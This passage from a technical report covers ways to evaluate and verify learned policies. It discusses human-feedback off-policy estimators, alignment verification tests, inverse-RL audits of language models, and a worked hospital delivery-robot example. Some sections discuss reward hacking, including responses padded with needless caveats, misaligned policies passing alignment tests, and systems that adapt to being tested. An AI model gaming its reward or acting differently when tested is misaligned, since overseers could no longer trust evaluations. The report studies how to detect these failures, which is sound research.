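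Clinicians have reacted cautiously. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah said OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The Society of Critical Care Medicine, in SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, argued that outcomes depend more on the severity of the shock than on any time limit, though early vasopressin may be reasonable for some patients. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reported that the researchers plan to use the model in clinical practice.

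*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, a randomised trial in which hospitals switch between starting vasopressin at a low norepinephrine dose (0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute) and at a high one (0.4). Doctors can depart from either threshold when a patient needs something else. The trial can show whether starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose helps, as the OVISS rule implies. Because both thresholds are fixed, it can't show whether a learned rule chooses when to start vasopressin better than a doctor would.

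## Estimating how people would rate the policy

The estimators described so far work best with a reward for every logged step. A programmed reward function provides these, but a person usually gives a single score at the end of an episode. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023) set out to estimate the average score, or human return, that a new policy would get, using only old episodes and their scores.

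### One number for a whole episode

A programmed reward is always the same for the same step, and an evaluator can compute it even for steps nobody has taken. An evaluator can't compute a patient's score this way, and the score also depends on things the log doesn't record. For example, Gao and colleagues note that a patient's satisfaction with a diabetes treatment can vary with how active the patient was that day. They therefore treat the human reward at each step as a random draw.

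The simplest way to use a final score is to credit all of it to the last step and give every earlier step zero. With importance sampling, this loses the advantage of the per-decision form. In the earlier example of 1,000 five-crowd rounds, the standard error would rise from 6 back to 21. Fitted Q-evaluation also does worse, because it must carry the score back from the last step through all the others, and sessions in one of the studies below had at least 300 steps.

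Gao and colleagues prove that knowing the true human reward at each step never increases the variance of importance sampling if expected rewards are nonnegative and the weights are positively correlated with the weighted rewards. They expect the second condition to hold when a policy mostly avoids low-scoring situations, as it should after the screening that usually precedes tests on people. An evaluator looking for misaligned policies can't assume that a policy avoids those situations.

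### Spreading the score over the steps

Since nobody records the human reward at each step, the method reconstructs it:

1. A first network compresses each logged step, along with what led up to it, into a short list of numbers. It learns to reproduce the situations, the training rewards and the final human return from these numbers. Steps from policies with similar human returns tend to end up close together.
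2. A second network reads the whole episode and assigns a human reward r̂ to every step. Its training pushes the discounted rewards to add up to the person's score G, so that Σ γᵗ r̂ₜ = G.
3. Countless splits satisfy that equation, so a penalty narrows them down. For each step, the method finds the most similar steps in the log and pulls the reward towards (1 − γ)Gⱼ, where Gⱼ is the score of the episode that contains similar step j. A constant reward of this size would add up to Gⱼ over a very long episode.
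4. The evaluator puts the reconstructed rewards into the log and runs an ordinary estimator.

Suppose a hospital visitor privately gives the delivery robot 3 points for each crowd where it waits and 0 for each crowd it goes through, but reports only the total. In one logged round with three crowds, the operator waits at the first, goes through the second and waits at the third, so the score is 6. Without discounting, splitting the score equally gives each step a third of it, or 2 points.

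| Crowd | Action | Average score of rounds with a similar step | Equal share | Reconstructed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waited | 8.4 | 2.8 | 2.33 |
| 2 | Went through | 5.4 | 1.8 | 1.33 |
| 3 | Waited | 8.4 | 2.8 | 2.33 |

The shares add up to 7.4, so a simple version of the method subtracts about 0.47 from each to bring the total down to 6.

The reconstruction correctly gives going through the lowest reward, but that reward is still too high. The gap between the two actions is 1 point instead of 3, because operators usually waited at the other crowds in the same round, and those waits raised the score. If the evaluator treated every logged round this way and ran fitted Q-evaluation, the estimate for the robot would be 5.6 points per round, well above the true figure of 3.6 but still below the operators' 8.1. Trained networks may make different errors, but the penalty would also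 pull their estimates towards whole-episode averages.

### Four patients with Parkinson's disease

Gao and colleagues first tested the method on deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send electrical pulses into the brain. A policy adjusted the strength of the pulses every two seconds. The training reward penalised strong pulses, which drain the battery, and high beta power, a brain signal associated with the disease. Half of the human return was the patient's own satisfaction rating from 1 to 10, and the other half was split equally between measurements of hand-grasp speed and tremor.

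The researchers tested six candidate policies for each of the four patients, running each policy for more than 100 minutes to find its true human return. Clinicians had screened the candidates beforehand. The policies could only choose strengths within a safe range, and each had to show at least moderate benefit before extended testing.

| Patient | Rank correlation of training and human returns | Best human return | Human return of the policy ranked first by training return | Human return of the policy ranked second |
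|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 187 | 182 | 105 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 240 | 229 | 186 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 166 | 164 | 69 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 155 | 155 | 66 |

The training reward was a poor guide to the human ranking. For all four patients, the policy with the second-best training return had the worst human return. For patient 2, the top two policies had nearly equal training returns (−79.2 and −80.6), but one had more than twice the human return of the other.

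The logs came from a random controller, a hand-tuned controller and early learned policies, most of which did much worse than the candidates. Averaged over the four patients, the results with the score left at the last step and with the score spread out were:

| Estimator | Error, last step | Error, spread out | Rank correlation, last step | Rank correlation, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
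| Doubly robust | 1.12 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| DICE | 2.28 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Spreading out the score helped with every estimator on average, though for patient 1 it nearly doubled the error of DICE.

The method did not help with picking the best policy. The policy with the highest estimate had a human return that was on average 4% to 6% below the best, whether or not the method spread out the score. Choosing by training return would have given a shortfall of only about 2%. Gao and colleagues attribute the small losses to the screening, which left several policies with similar human returns. The method's advantage was in ranking the whole set, which matters more when some candidates are bad.

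### Students and their exam gains

The other human study used a tutoring system in a university probability course. For each of 12 problems, the policy chose whether the student would work alone, get hints or see the full solution. The training reward was 1 if the answer was at least 80% correct and 0 otherwise. It was also 0 whenever the system showed the solution. The human return was the student's improvement between two exams, adjusted for the starting score. This measured learning, so the study can't show whether the method predicts what students think of a tutor. Training and human returns were only weakly correlated in all five years.

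The log came from 1,148 of the 1,288 students, who studied in the first four years. In the fifth year, the remaining 140 studied under four target policies, one of which acted at random. A departmental committee oversaw the system to protect students' academic performance. In the table below, each arrow shows how the result changes when the gain is spread across the steps instead of left at the last one.

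| Estimator | Error | Rank correlation | Return lost by choosing the top estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.40 → 0.80 | 36% → 41% |
| Doubly robust | 1.03 → 0.86 | 0.40 → 0.53 | 41% → 41% |
| DICE | 2.33 → 1.01 | 0.33 → 0.53 | 45% → 37% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.98 → 0.59 | 0.40 → 0.47 | 41% → 41% |

Only DICE got better at choosing the top policy. With four policies, a rank correlation of 0.80 means that two neighbouring policies are swapped, and for importance sampling these were probably the top two. Using the first network alone to predict the return gave the smallest loss, 28%, but with a standard error of 19 percentage points. The better rank correlations would have been little help to a hospital that wanted to release only one policy.

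### When people compare instead of rate

Logged human feedback on language models usually consists of comparisons instead of scores. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) use people's rankings of an old model's responses to estimate how well a new model would agree with people. They define a policy's value as the probability that a person's favourite of the K responses it lists is the one it put first.

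Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and people always prefer B. The old model puts B first 20% of the time and the new one 70%. Importance sampling counts each logged list with B first as 3.5 agreements and each list with A first as none. The estimate averages 70%, which is correct, but it is noisy. Bhargava and colleagues reduce the noise by assuming that people's preferences don't depend on the order of the list. Every list then contributes the new model's probability of putting B first, 0.7, and needs no weight. If there are more possible answers than the person saw, the estimator weights each set of answers by how much more likely the new model is than the old one to produce it.

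The test used 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven responses. Nectar comes from a project on AI feedback, so the results provide little evidence about human raters. The set-based estimator was the most accurate for lists of more than two responses, and ordinary importance sampling was the least accurate at every list length.

This definition of value compares a policy's responses only with each other, so, like other preference data, it can't show whether all of them are bad. It can also underrate a good model, since one that alternates between two excellent answers scores about 50%.

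In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this by estimating how often people would prefer the new policy's response to a fixed reference policy's. Their estimator is doubly robust and uses a model of people's preferences in place of the fitted values. It doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model, which can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

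The operators' choices are the natural baseline for judging the delivery robot's. If people prefer waiting to going through 95% of the time, and are indifferent when the robot and the operators do the same thing, they would prefer the robot's choice in about 27% of crowds. Even a robot that always waited would reach only 55%, because the operators usually wait too. A pass mark of 60% would therefore reject every possible policy.

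The theory of such estimates shows where the data have to be good. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse a method that learns a reward function from people's choices and then runs fitted Q-evaluation with it. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bound on the expected error has this form:

error ≤ H · [κ₁ · e_log + (κ₁ + κ₂) · e_pref]

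H is the number of steps. The terms e_log and e_pref shrink as the log and the set of preferences grow. κ₁ measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the log, and κ₂ measures how far it is from the behaviour people compared. Because κ₁ and κ₂ are added, not multiplied, a mismatch in the preference data doesn't amplify a mismatch in the log. But if people compared only different ways of waiting, κ₂ would be very large and the bound would be useless for a robot that goes through.

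The analysis also lets people choose a reference option whose reward is fixed at 0, because comparisons alone determine the reward only up to an additive constant. It assumes that the same reward function underlies every choice.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the mismatch during training. As the policy changes, the method refits the reward model, giving more weight to old comparisons between responses that the current policy is likely to produce. This requires no new comparisons, but reweighting old ones cannot show how people would rate a response unlike any they saw.

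### Do old ratings predict reactions to new behaviour?

All these methods assume that people would judge new behaviour by the same standard they applied to the old, which many experiments can't test. For example, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) learns a reward from a fixed set of ratings, but its offline tests calculate those ratings from the simulator's reward, so the standard stays the same even when the behaviour is unfamiliar.

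In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested the assumption more directly, though with language models as the raters. They used 4,961 prompts and five versions of a chatbot, one of them deliberately unhelpful. A cheap model scored every response, and GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, which in practice would come from human experts.

Reweighting the old chatbot's responses ranked pairs of chatbots correctly 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. It failed because coverage was poor, with only 19% to 49% of the logged responses typical of the chatbots that differed from the original. The effective sample size did not reveal this problem, because it was above 80% of the full sample for every chatbot after the researchers smoothed the weights. Generating new responses and converting the cheap scores to the reference scale raised the accuracy to 94%.

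The conversion came from the old chatbot's responses, so Landesberg and Narayan checked whether it still held for each new one. Their audit takes 50 to 200 new reference scores per policy and tests whether the predictions are right on average. Three chatbots passed, but the predictions for the unhelpful one were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every chatbot got the same prompts, so a check for unfamiliar situations would have missed this. Opposite errors in different groups can still cancel out in the average, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest a finer check when more is at stake.

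A language model can write new responses for raters without acting in the world, but a robot has to act to make a new delivery round. The hospital can still test the assumption on its log by grouping rounds by behaviour. Suppose an evaluator trained on three-crowd rounds with at most one pass-through predicts a score of 3 for rounds with two. If 100 such rounds average 1.8, with a standard deviation of 2, the gap is six standard errors. Visitors evidently mind the second pass-through more than the first, so the old scores can't be extended to a robot that often makes two.

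Operators rarely go through two of the three crowds, so the hospital would need a log of about 3,700 rounds to find 100 in which they did. They go through all three in only one of every 1,000 rounds, but the robot would do so in 22% of its rounds. The hospital has almost no evidence of how people would react to those rounds.

### Different raters and new people

Raters' standards can also change while the policy stays the same. Visitors may get used to the robot, or a widely reported accident may make them wary. To detect this, the hospital could show raters the same 50 old videos every few months. If the average rating falls from 6 to 5, the raters' standards have changed, and scores from before and after the change don't belong in the same estimate. Landesberg and Narayan likewise recommend repeating their audit for each period and group of users.

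Conflict between raters is harder to handle. Gao and colleagues had one score per episode, and note that their method would need substantial changes if third parties such as clinicians gave conflicting scores. If the scores of ward staff and visitors were pooled, the penalty would pull a visitor's reconstructed reward for a pass-through towards the staff's scores for similar ones, blurring the disagreement between the groups. It would be better to reconstruct and evaluate each group's rewards separately, even though this leaves less data for each estimate.

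A policy may be applied to people who are not in the log. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, studied this problem with the same tutoring system and the same split of 1,148 and 140 students. They grouped past students by the information available about them at the start, estimated which policy was best for each group, and matched each new student to a group on arrival.

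Two small groups of students had done badly in earlier years. One rushed through the questions, and the other overused hints and still made more mistakes. In the new semester, these groups' average learning gains were −11.7 and −19.9 under policies chosen by standard estimators for the whole population, compared with 24.0 and 31.7 under policies chosen for each group. The two larger groups, which included most of the students, improved about equally under both approaches.

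The small groups had 12 and 6 students in the new semester, and the 95% interval for the −19.9 estimate ran from −72.1 to 32.4. The evidence of harm is therefore reasonably good for the students who rushed and very weak for those who overused hints. Grouping also doesn't work for people unlike anyone in the log. For example, if no logged round included a visitor who uses a wheelchair, the group nearest to such a visitor will consist of people who can step aside easily.

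## Testing a policy's choices with a small set of questions

An evaluator can also test a policy with a set of questions, each asking what the policy would do in a given situation. The robot doesn't have to move, so this method suits an agent that has never acted. Deciding which answers are right is the expensive part. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, finds that every method based on human verdicts is limited by the cost of those verdicts, so the evaluator wants to ask as few questions as possible.

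Brown and colleagues call this problem *value alignment verification*. They look for a single test that works for any agent. The test only has to separate aligned agents from misaligned ones, which takes less information than estimating a return. The aim is still to find the smallest set of questions that keeps false passes (misaligned policies that pass) and false fails (acceptable policies that fail) within chosen limits. The hospital might set the limits at 1% for false passes and 20% for false fails, because passing a bad robot puts visitors at risk, while failing a good one only leads to some retraining.

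If a policy could do anything in each state, a tester could not use its choice in one corridor to predict its choice in the next, and would have to ask about every state. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the robot is *rational*, meaning that it only takes actions with the highest value under some reward function of its own, and that this reward function is a weighted sum of features that the human also uses. For the delivery robot, the features are minutes lost and people displaced, and the hospital's weights are −1 and −5.

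### Which rewards lead to the right behaviour?

Suppose the robot meets only two kinds of crowd. The one in the corridor clears in two minutes, and the one in the lift lobby takes ten. Going through either crowd displaces one person. By the hospital's reward, the robot should wait in the corridor (−2, against −5 for going through) and go through in the lobby (−5, against −10 for waiting).

Let m be the robot's own penalty for a lost minute and p its penalty for a displaced person. The hospital's preferred behaviour is optimal for the robot whenever 2m ≤ p and p ≤ 10m. The rewards that satisfy these conditions form the *consistent reward set* of that behaviour, an idea that goes back to work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. In general, the conditions are

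w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) ≥ 0

where w is the list of weights, a is an action the policy takes in state s, and b is any alternative. Φ(s, a) is the total amount of each feature, discounted, that follows from taking action a in state s and then keeping to the policy.

This set is too permissive for a test because it includes rewards that are compatible with good behaviour but don't ensure it. If m = p = 0, the robot is indifferent between all its options, so it is free to push through every crowd. If p = 2m, it is indifferent between waiting and going through in the corridor.

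Brown and colleagues fix this by making the inequalities strict. For every action people consider best in a state and every action they consider worse, the robot's weights must make the second strictly worse than the first. The weights that meet all these conditions form the *aligned reward polytope*, a region with flat sides. The proof first shows that if the strict inequalities hold, the human's best policy is also best under the robot's reward. Since every action people consider worse is also strictly worse under that reward, a rational robot never takes one.

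In the example, the polytope is 2m < p < 10m, so a displaced person must count for between 2 and 10 minutes. A robot that counts a displaced person as 3 minutes passes, even though the hospital's own value is 5, because it makes the right choice in both places. A robot that counts only minutes has p = 0 and fails.

The range depends on which situations the tester included. If some crowds take four minutes to clear, people would rather wait (−4) than go through (−5), but the robot with a weight of 3 would go through and fall short by 1, twice the hospital's ε of 0.5. Adding this situation narrows the range to between 4 and 10. An evaluator who takes the situations from the log therefore cannot certify the robot for kinds of crowds the operators never met.

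The polytope can also be too strict. When people consider two actions equally good, the polytope requires the robot to rank both above every worse action, even though a robot that always took one of the two would do no harm.

### What the tester can ask for

How many questions it takes to check the inequalities depends on what the robot can report.

| The tester asks for | In the example | Questions needed |
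|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | m and p | 1 |
| Rewards of single situations | the reward for one lost minute, then for one displaced person | at most k, the number of features (2) |
| Values | V and Q for a few situations | at most k(d + 1), or 6 if d = 2 |
| Preferences between trajectories | two minutes or one displaced person; ten minutes or one displaced person | 2 |
| Actions | what the policy does in each place | no finite number gives certainty |

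Value questions work because a reward is the difference between two values, R(s) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)]. Calculating the average, E[V(s′)], requires a value for each situation that could come next, and d is the largest number of such situations. Each preference answer directly supplies one inequality. If the tester picks the trajectories at random, the number of preferences needed grows only logarithmically with the precision required.

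Many inequalities are redundant. If the hospital also had a corridor with a one-minute wait, it would add the condition p > m, which already follows from the other two. The tester can find redundant conditions by removing one at a time and using linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to check whether the rest imply it.

Choosing between these questions is harder with an offline agent. The engineers know the training reward, so they could check its weights without involving the robot, and the minutes-only reward would fail immediately. But Li and colleagues' experiments with deliberately wrong rewards showed that offline agents often don't do what their reward encourages. The agent's Q-values are closer to its behaviour, but conservative training uses a penalty to lower some of them, so a reward inferred from them would partly reflect that penalty. The agent's actions affect visitors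 directly, and an evaluator can always obtain them, but they give the weakest guarantee.

### Asking a black box for actions

Brown and colleagues prove that if the evaluator can see only which action the policy picks, no finite number of questions can establish exact alignment. A policy that acts at random always has some chance of answering every question correctly, however many there are.

The trained robot goes through the crowded corridor 60% of the time. If the evaluator presents the corridor five times and fails any robot that goes through at least once, this robot passes with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Robots closer to the limit are harder to catch. One that goes through 20% of the time passes the same test 33% of the time, even though it falls short by 0.6, which is still over the limit. The limit corresponds to going through one time in six, and the evaluator needs 26 repetitions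 to keep false passes to 1% for every policy beyond it. With that many repetitions, a clone of the operators, which goes through 10% of the time and is within the limit, would fail 94% of the time.

Counting the pass-throughs is better. With 280 repetitions and at most 36 pass-throughs allowed, a policy right at the limit passes the test about 5% of the time, and the clone fails it about 5% of the time. This is a lot of questions for one corridor, but a computer can run them in seconds.

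Developers testing their own policy can usually read the action probabilities directly from the network, so sampling matters mostly for outsiders, such as a hospital testing a robot it has bought.

### Choosing the situations

In principle, the tester could search directly for the best set of states. Brown and colleagues describe a method in which the tester computes the best policy for many reward functions, measures how often each misaligned policy's action in each state reveals the misalignment, and tries ever larger sets of states until even the policy that is hardest to catch has a small enough chance of passing. They consider this intractable for all but the simplest problems and compare three shortcuts instead. In each shortcut, the tester asks the policy for one action per chosen state and accepts only an action that is optimal under the human's reward.

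The *critical-state* method picks the states where the choice matters most, those where the best action's value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold t. The idea comes from *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), a study of when people take control from a policy. For the delivery robot, the gap is 1.5 in the crowded corridor and 2.5 in the lobby. With t at 2, the test contains only the lobby, and a robot that optimizes only for minutes passes because it goes through the lobby, as people want. Lowering t to 1 adds the corridor, where that robot fails. But in a hospital with forty similar corridors, the test would then repeat the same question forty times.

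*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced an algorithm that looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that would convey a reward function to a learner. The *machine-teaching* method turns these demonstrations into a test. The tester hides the actions and asks the policy to fill them in. One delivery round through both the corridor and the lobby would cover both conditions, but the tester would also ask about every empty corridor on the way.

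The *polytope* method computes the inequalities, drops the redundant ones, and tests the robot only on the states that produced the rest. For the delivery robot, that means two questions. Each inequality compares two actions assuming the human's best policy takes over afterwards, but the robot's answer depends on what it would do next itself. A misaligned robot can therefore pass by choosing the right first step for a bad reason.

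Brown and colleagues tested these methods in random grid worlds, on agents that each followed the best policy for a randomly drawn reward. Tests that used reward weights or trajectory preferences made no errors. Among the action-based tests, machine teaching was almost perfect. The polytope method needed fewer questions but produced more false passes. The critical-state method needed far more questions than either, and the number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward did not become more complex.

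For a release decision, the machine-teaching test looks like the best of the three, since wrongly passing a policy is the more serious mistake and asking it extra questions takes little effort. But every agent in these trials was designed to be rational, so we can't tell from them how well the tests would work on a policy that doesn't always choose the same action in the same situation.

### When people can't state their weights

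All of this assumes that someone can write down the hospital's −1 and −5. If people can only compare trajectories, their answers have to supply the inequalities. Brown and colleagues build the test in four steps:

1. An algorithm asks a person to compare pairs of trajectories, choosing pairs that reveal the most, and estimates a range of plausible reward weights.
2. The tester deletes repeated questions.
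3. The tester deletes questions where the two trajectories differ in value by less than ε, according to the average of the plausible weights. An acceptable robot could reasonably get these wrong.
4. The tester deletes redundant questions.

A robot passes if it agrees with the person on every question that remains.

They tried this in a driving simulator, first with a simulated human, a program whose preferences came from a known reward function. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them used six questions selected from 100 comparisons. Collecting more than 50 comparisons improved accuracy very little. A reward function counted as aligned if it gave the right answer to every sufficiently clear-cut question on a list of at least 1,000. The answers to the six questions therefore accurately predicted the answers to those on the long list, but nobody measured how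 the resulting drivers would behave.

The pilot study with real preferences, which Brown and colleagues supplied themselves, reached 72% accuracy at best. They judged a reward function to be aligned if its best trajectory looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it ignores situations that a sensible driver rarely gets into. They aimed for roughly equal numbers of aligned and misaligned rewards, so guessing would score about 50%. The 72% was the highest result across many settings of ε on the same data, so a new sample would probably give a lower figure. The drop from 100% suggests that people's answers cause more of the difficulty than the geometry does.

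An evaluator can reach a verdict while the weights are still uncertain by bounding the policy's shortfall across the weights that fit people's answers. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, 2022) describes a robot that does the same calculation, using the human rewards that fit the demonstrations so far, to decide whether it needs more demonstrations. If people's answers put the weight of a displaced person between 3 and 7 minutes, the delivery robot's shortfall in the crowded corridor is between 0.6 and 3.0. Even the lowest figure is above 0.5, so the hospital can reject the robot without asking more questions.

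### Two environments that stand for all the others

A test designed for one environment may not work in another. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester with enough control over the environment needs only two questions to cover every environment with the same states and the same human reward function. The proof builds on *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Amin and Singh (2016) showed that recovering an agent's reward function, which is harder than checking one, takes only a small, logarithmic number of environments if the observer can choose them.

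The construction resembles how economists measure how much someone values an outcome, by offering a gamble in its place. The tester rescales the human's rewards so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. In every other state of both test environments, the robot can either stay there forever or take a gamble that puts it permanently in the best state with probability α and in the worst state otherwise. For each of these states, the tester sets α slightly below the state's rescaled reward in the first environment and slightly above it in the second. An aligned robot stays in each of these states in the first environment and gambles in each of them in the second.

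Suppose the hospital robot's states are moving freely (reward 0), waiting (−2) and displacing someone (−5). Rescaled, they score 1, 0.6 and 0. The margin around each reward is ε(1 − γ)/2, which is 0.005 with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and the usual ε of 0.5 rescaled to 0.1. To pass, a waiting robot must therefore refuse a 59.5% chance of moving freely and accept a 60.5% chance. The robot that counts a displaced person as 3 minutes takes both gambles, because waiting scores only 0.33 under its own reward. It passed the test for the two particular crowds in the corridor and the lobby, but it fails this one, which covers every possible hospital.

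If the robot passes both questions, its rescaled reward is within the margin in every state. Errors of that size add up to at most ε/2 over a discounted future. They can make the best policy look up to ε/2 worse and the robot's policy look up to ε/2 better, so the robot's policy falls short of the best one by at most ε.

The theorem depends on very generous assumptions. Each of the two "questions" requires a complete policy as its answer, so a building with a million states would need two million answers. The tester must be able to build environments where a robot can be trapped in a corridor forever or sent into a crowd at random. The robot must also work out the best policy for each new environment from its own reward. A frozen offline policy can't do this, because it maps situations to actions as it learned to from one hospital's log, and it wouldn't act differently if the consequences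 of its actions changed. The theorem suits an agent that plans from an explicit reward function, but an evaluator who had that function could read it directly instead of running the test.

### Shared features and rational agents

Brown and colleagues say that shared features are their biggest assumption. The hospital example shows the problem, because its reward leaves out blocked fire doors. A robot with weights of −1 and −5 and a small bonus for waiting in doorways would answer both the corridor and lobby questions correctly, but it would then block fire doors while it waited.

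The paper offers three replies. First, features can be arbitrarily complex, and can include ones a neural network has learned, so a weighted sum isn't much of a restriction. Second, robots can detect when their features fail to explain what a person wants, and ask about what is missing. Third, an approximate match may be good enough. The paper cites the driving pilot as tentative evidence for this, because its preferences came from people watching a screen, but the pilot's 72% accuracy is fairly weak support.

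Recent work gives the second reply some support. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee. The person always keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person was too busy with the cup to attend to it. The paper's method flags features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person had been attending to them. It then names the neglected feature and requests new demonstrations.

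In a study with 12 participants, the learned reward improved when the robot named the feature. It got slightly worse on average when the robot asked for more demonstrations without guidance or after showing what it had learned. The effects were small, about 2% of the full range of rewards in each direction, and the robot always named the right feature, which a real robot might not do. The method also chooses from a list of features that somebody has already drawn up. If the list included people's distance from the robot but not fire doors, the method could find out that people care about the distance but not that they care about the doors.

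The assumption of rationality fits offline agents less well. A rational agent mixes two actions only if it values them equally. The delivery robot goes through 60% of the time and waits 40%, although its training reward clearly favours going through, because conservative training pulled it towards the operators' habits. No reward function that favours one action over the other makes this behaviour rational. A policy cloned from the operators has the same problem. For policies like these, a tester cannot conclude anything about the lobby from a correct answer in the corridor. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that no finite set of answers can establish whether a system that adapts to being tested matches human values.

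The test is still useful in a smaller role. Its inequalities identify the situations that separate good rewards from bad ones, and an evaluator should read or sample the policy's action probabilities in those situations. A failure there is a real failure however the agent works internally, but a pass applies only to the situations tested and very similar ones.

### Working backwards from behaviour to a reward

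If an agent's training reward doesn't explain its behaviour, an evaluator can use *inverse reinforcement learning* to look for a reward that does. Its main difficulty is ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions can often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. Watching the agent in a second environment helps. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, for agents that favour better actions without always choosing the best one, two suitably different environments determine the reward up to an added constant.

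Two recent projects use the approach to audit language models. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to a model before and after training against toxic language. They treated each "after" response as preferred to the "before" response and estimated a distribution of reward functions that could explain those preferences. Because a toxicity classifier had supplied the training reward, they could compare their estimate with the true reward. The recovered reward was higher for the right response in 75.2% of pairs for a model with one billion parameters and 77.3% for one with eight billion.

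They then retrained the original model on the recovered reward. The reward from the first of five rounds of data produced a model that avoided toxic words by writing broken fragments. Rewards from the later rounds produced fluent text and cut toxicity about as much as the true reward did. Retraining is a demanding check on a recovered reward because errors in the reward show up in the behaviour of a model that optimises it.

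Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced ambiguity, which they measure by the logarithm of the volume of the distribution of rewards. This was −196 after one round of estimation and −897 after five. The distribution became much narrower, but its accuracy at predicting preferences hardly changed (76.0% and 75.2%). In exact Bayesian statistics, dividing the same data into rounds wouldn't change the final distribution. The narrowing must therefore come from extra data or from the approximation they used, and an auditor shouldn't take it as evidence that the reward is right.

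The uncertainty does seem useful as a warning sign. When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the spread of plausible rewards distinguished the resulting outputs from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58, but it was a weak baseline because it wasn't designed to detect stray keywords.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) assume in *IR³* that training multiplied the original model's probability for each response by exp(R/β), then rescaled the results to sum to 1. The delivery robot's conservative training did the same to the operators' probabilities, with α in place of β. The formula can therefore be inverted, so the robot's mixed behaviour, which ruled out the rational-agent tests, gives information about R.

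The operators' odds of going through the crowded corridor were 1 to 9, and the robot's are 3 to 2, which is 13.5 times higher. The natural logarithm of 13.5 is 2.6, and multiplying by the robot's α of 0.77 gives 2.0. The robot's value for going through is therefore 2 higher than for waiting, which equals the two minutes saved, with nothing subtracted for the displaced person. An outsider who doesn't know α can compare this corridor with a second one. Suppose crowds there take four minutes to clear, and operators still go through 10% of the time while the robot does so 95% of the time. The logarithm is then about 5.1, roughly twice as large. Doubling the minutes saved doubles the advantage only if the displaced person counts for nothing. If displacing a person had counted as much as one minute of waiting, the advantage would have tripled, from 1 to 3.

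Language models have too many possible responses to compute this sum, so Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the one response from the trained model among four from the original. The scores the network learns to assign are the recovered reward. In tests on five known reward models, the rank correlation between recovered and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. With GPT-4 as the judge, models trained on the recovered rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with models trained on the true rewards, so the two were almost indistinguishable.

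A recovered reward is a neural network, so the next step is to make it readable. A second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, splits each reward score into contributions from many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The auditor then looks for features that contribute unusually much to the reward scores of responses known to exploit the reward, such as padded answers. For a model that had learned to write at length, the method found 22 such features, which fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding. Their combined contribution scored 0.86 to 0.91 at identifying exploitative responses, on the same scale from chance to perfect, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules and the original reward.

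This diagnosis needs about 100 to 500 examples of a fault, so it can't find faults that nobody has thought of. The recovered reward is also fixed only up to a constant that differs between prompts, so it can rank responses to the same prompt but can't show whether the model does better on one prompt than on another.

Both methods explain how a trained model differs from its starting point, so they can't detect a fault the model shares with it. This further limit matters more for agents trained on human records. A perfect clone of the operators goes through crowds exactly as often as they do, so the odds don't change and the logarithm is 0. The audit would show no preference in a corridor where the hospital strongly prefers waiting.

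## Running the policy in simulators and scenario tests

When an evaluator queries a policy, the evaluator chooses every situation. In a *closed-loop* run, the policy's own actions produce the next situation, so its errors can lead it into situations that the log doesn't cover. Suppose the delivery robot drifts one centimetre to the right for every metre it travels. A step-by-step comparison with the operators' steering shows only tiny errors, because the operators kept correcting towards the middle of the corridor. When the robot drives itself, it is half a metre off course after 50 metres and is brushing past people seated along the wall.

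In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe all physical interaction as a loop of this kind, because a robot's actions change both its surroundings and what it observes next. Step-by-step checks of a driving policy can miss a lot. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the average distance between a planner's path and the human driver's had almost no correlation with the planner's score in closed-loop simulation.

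### Replays, simulators and generated video

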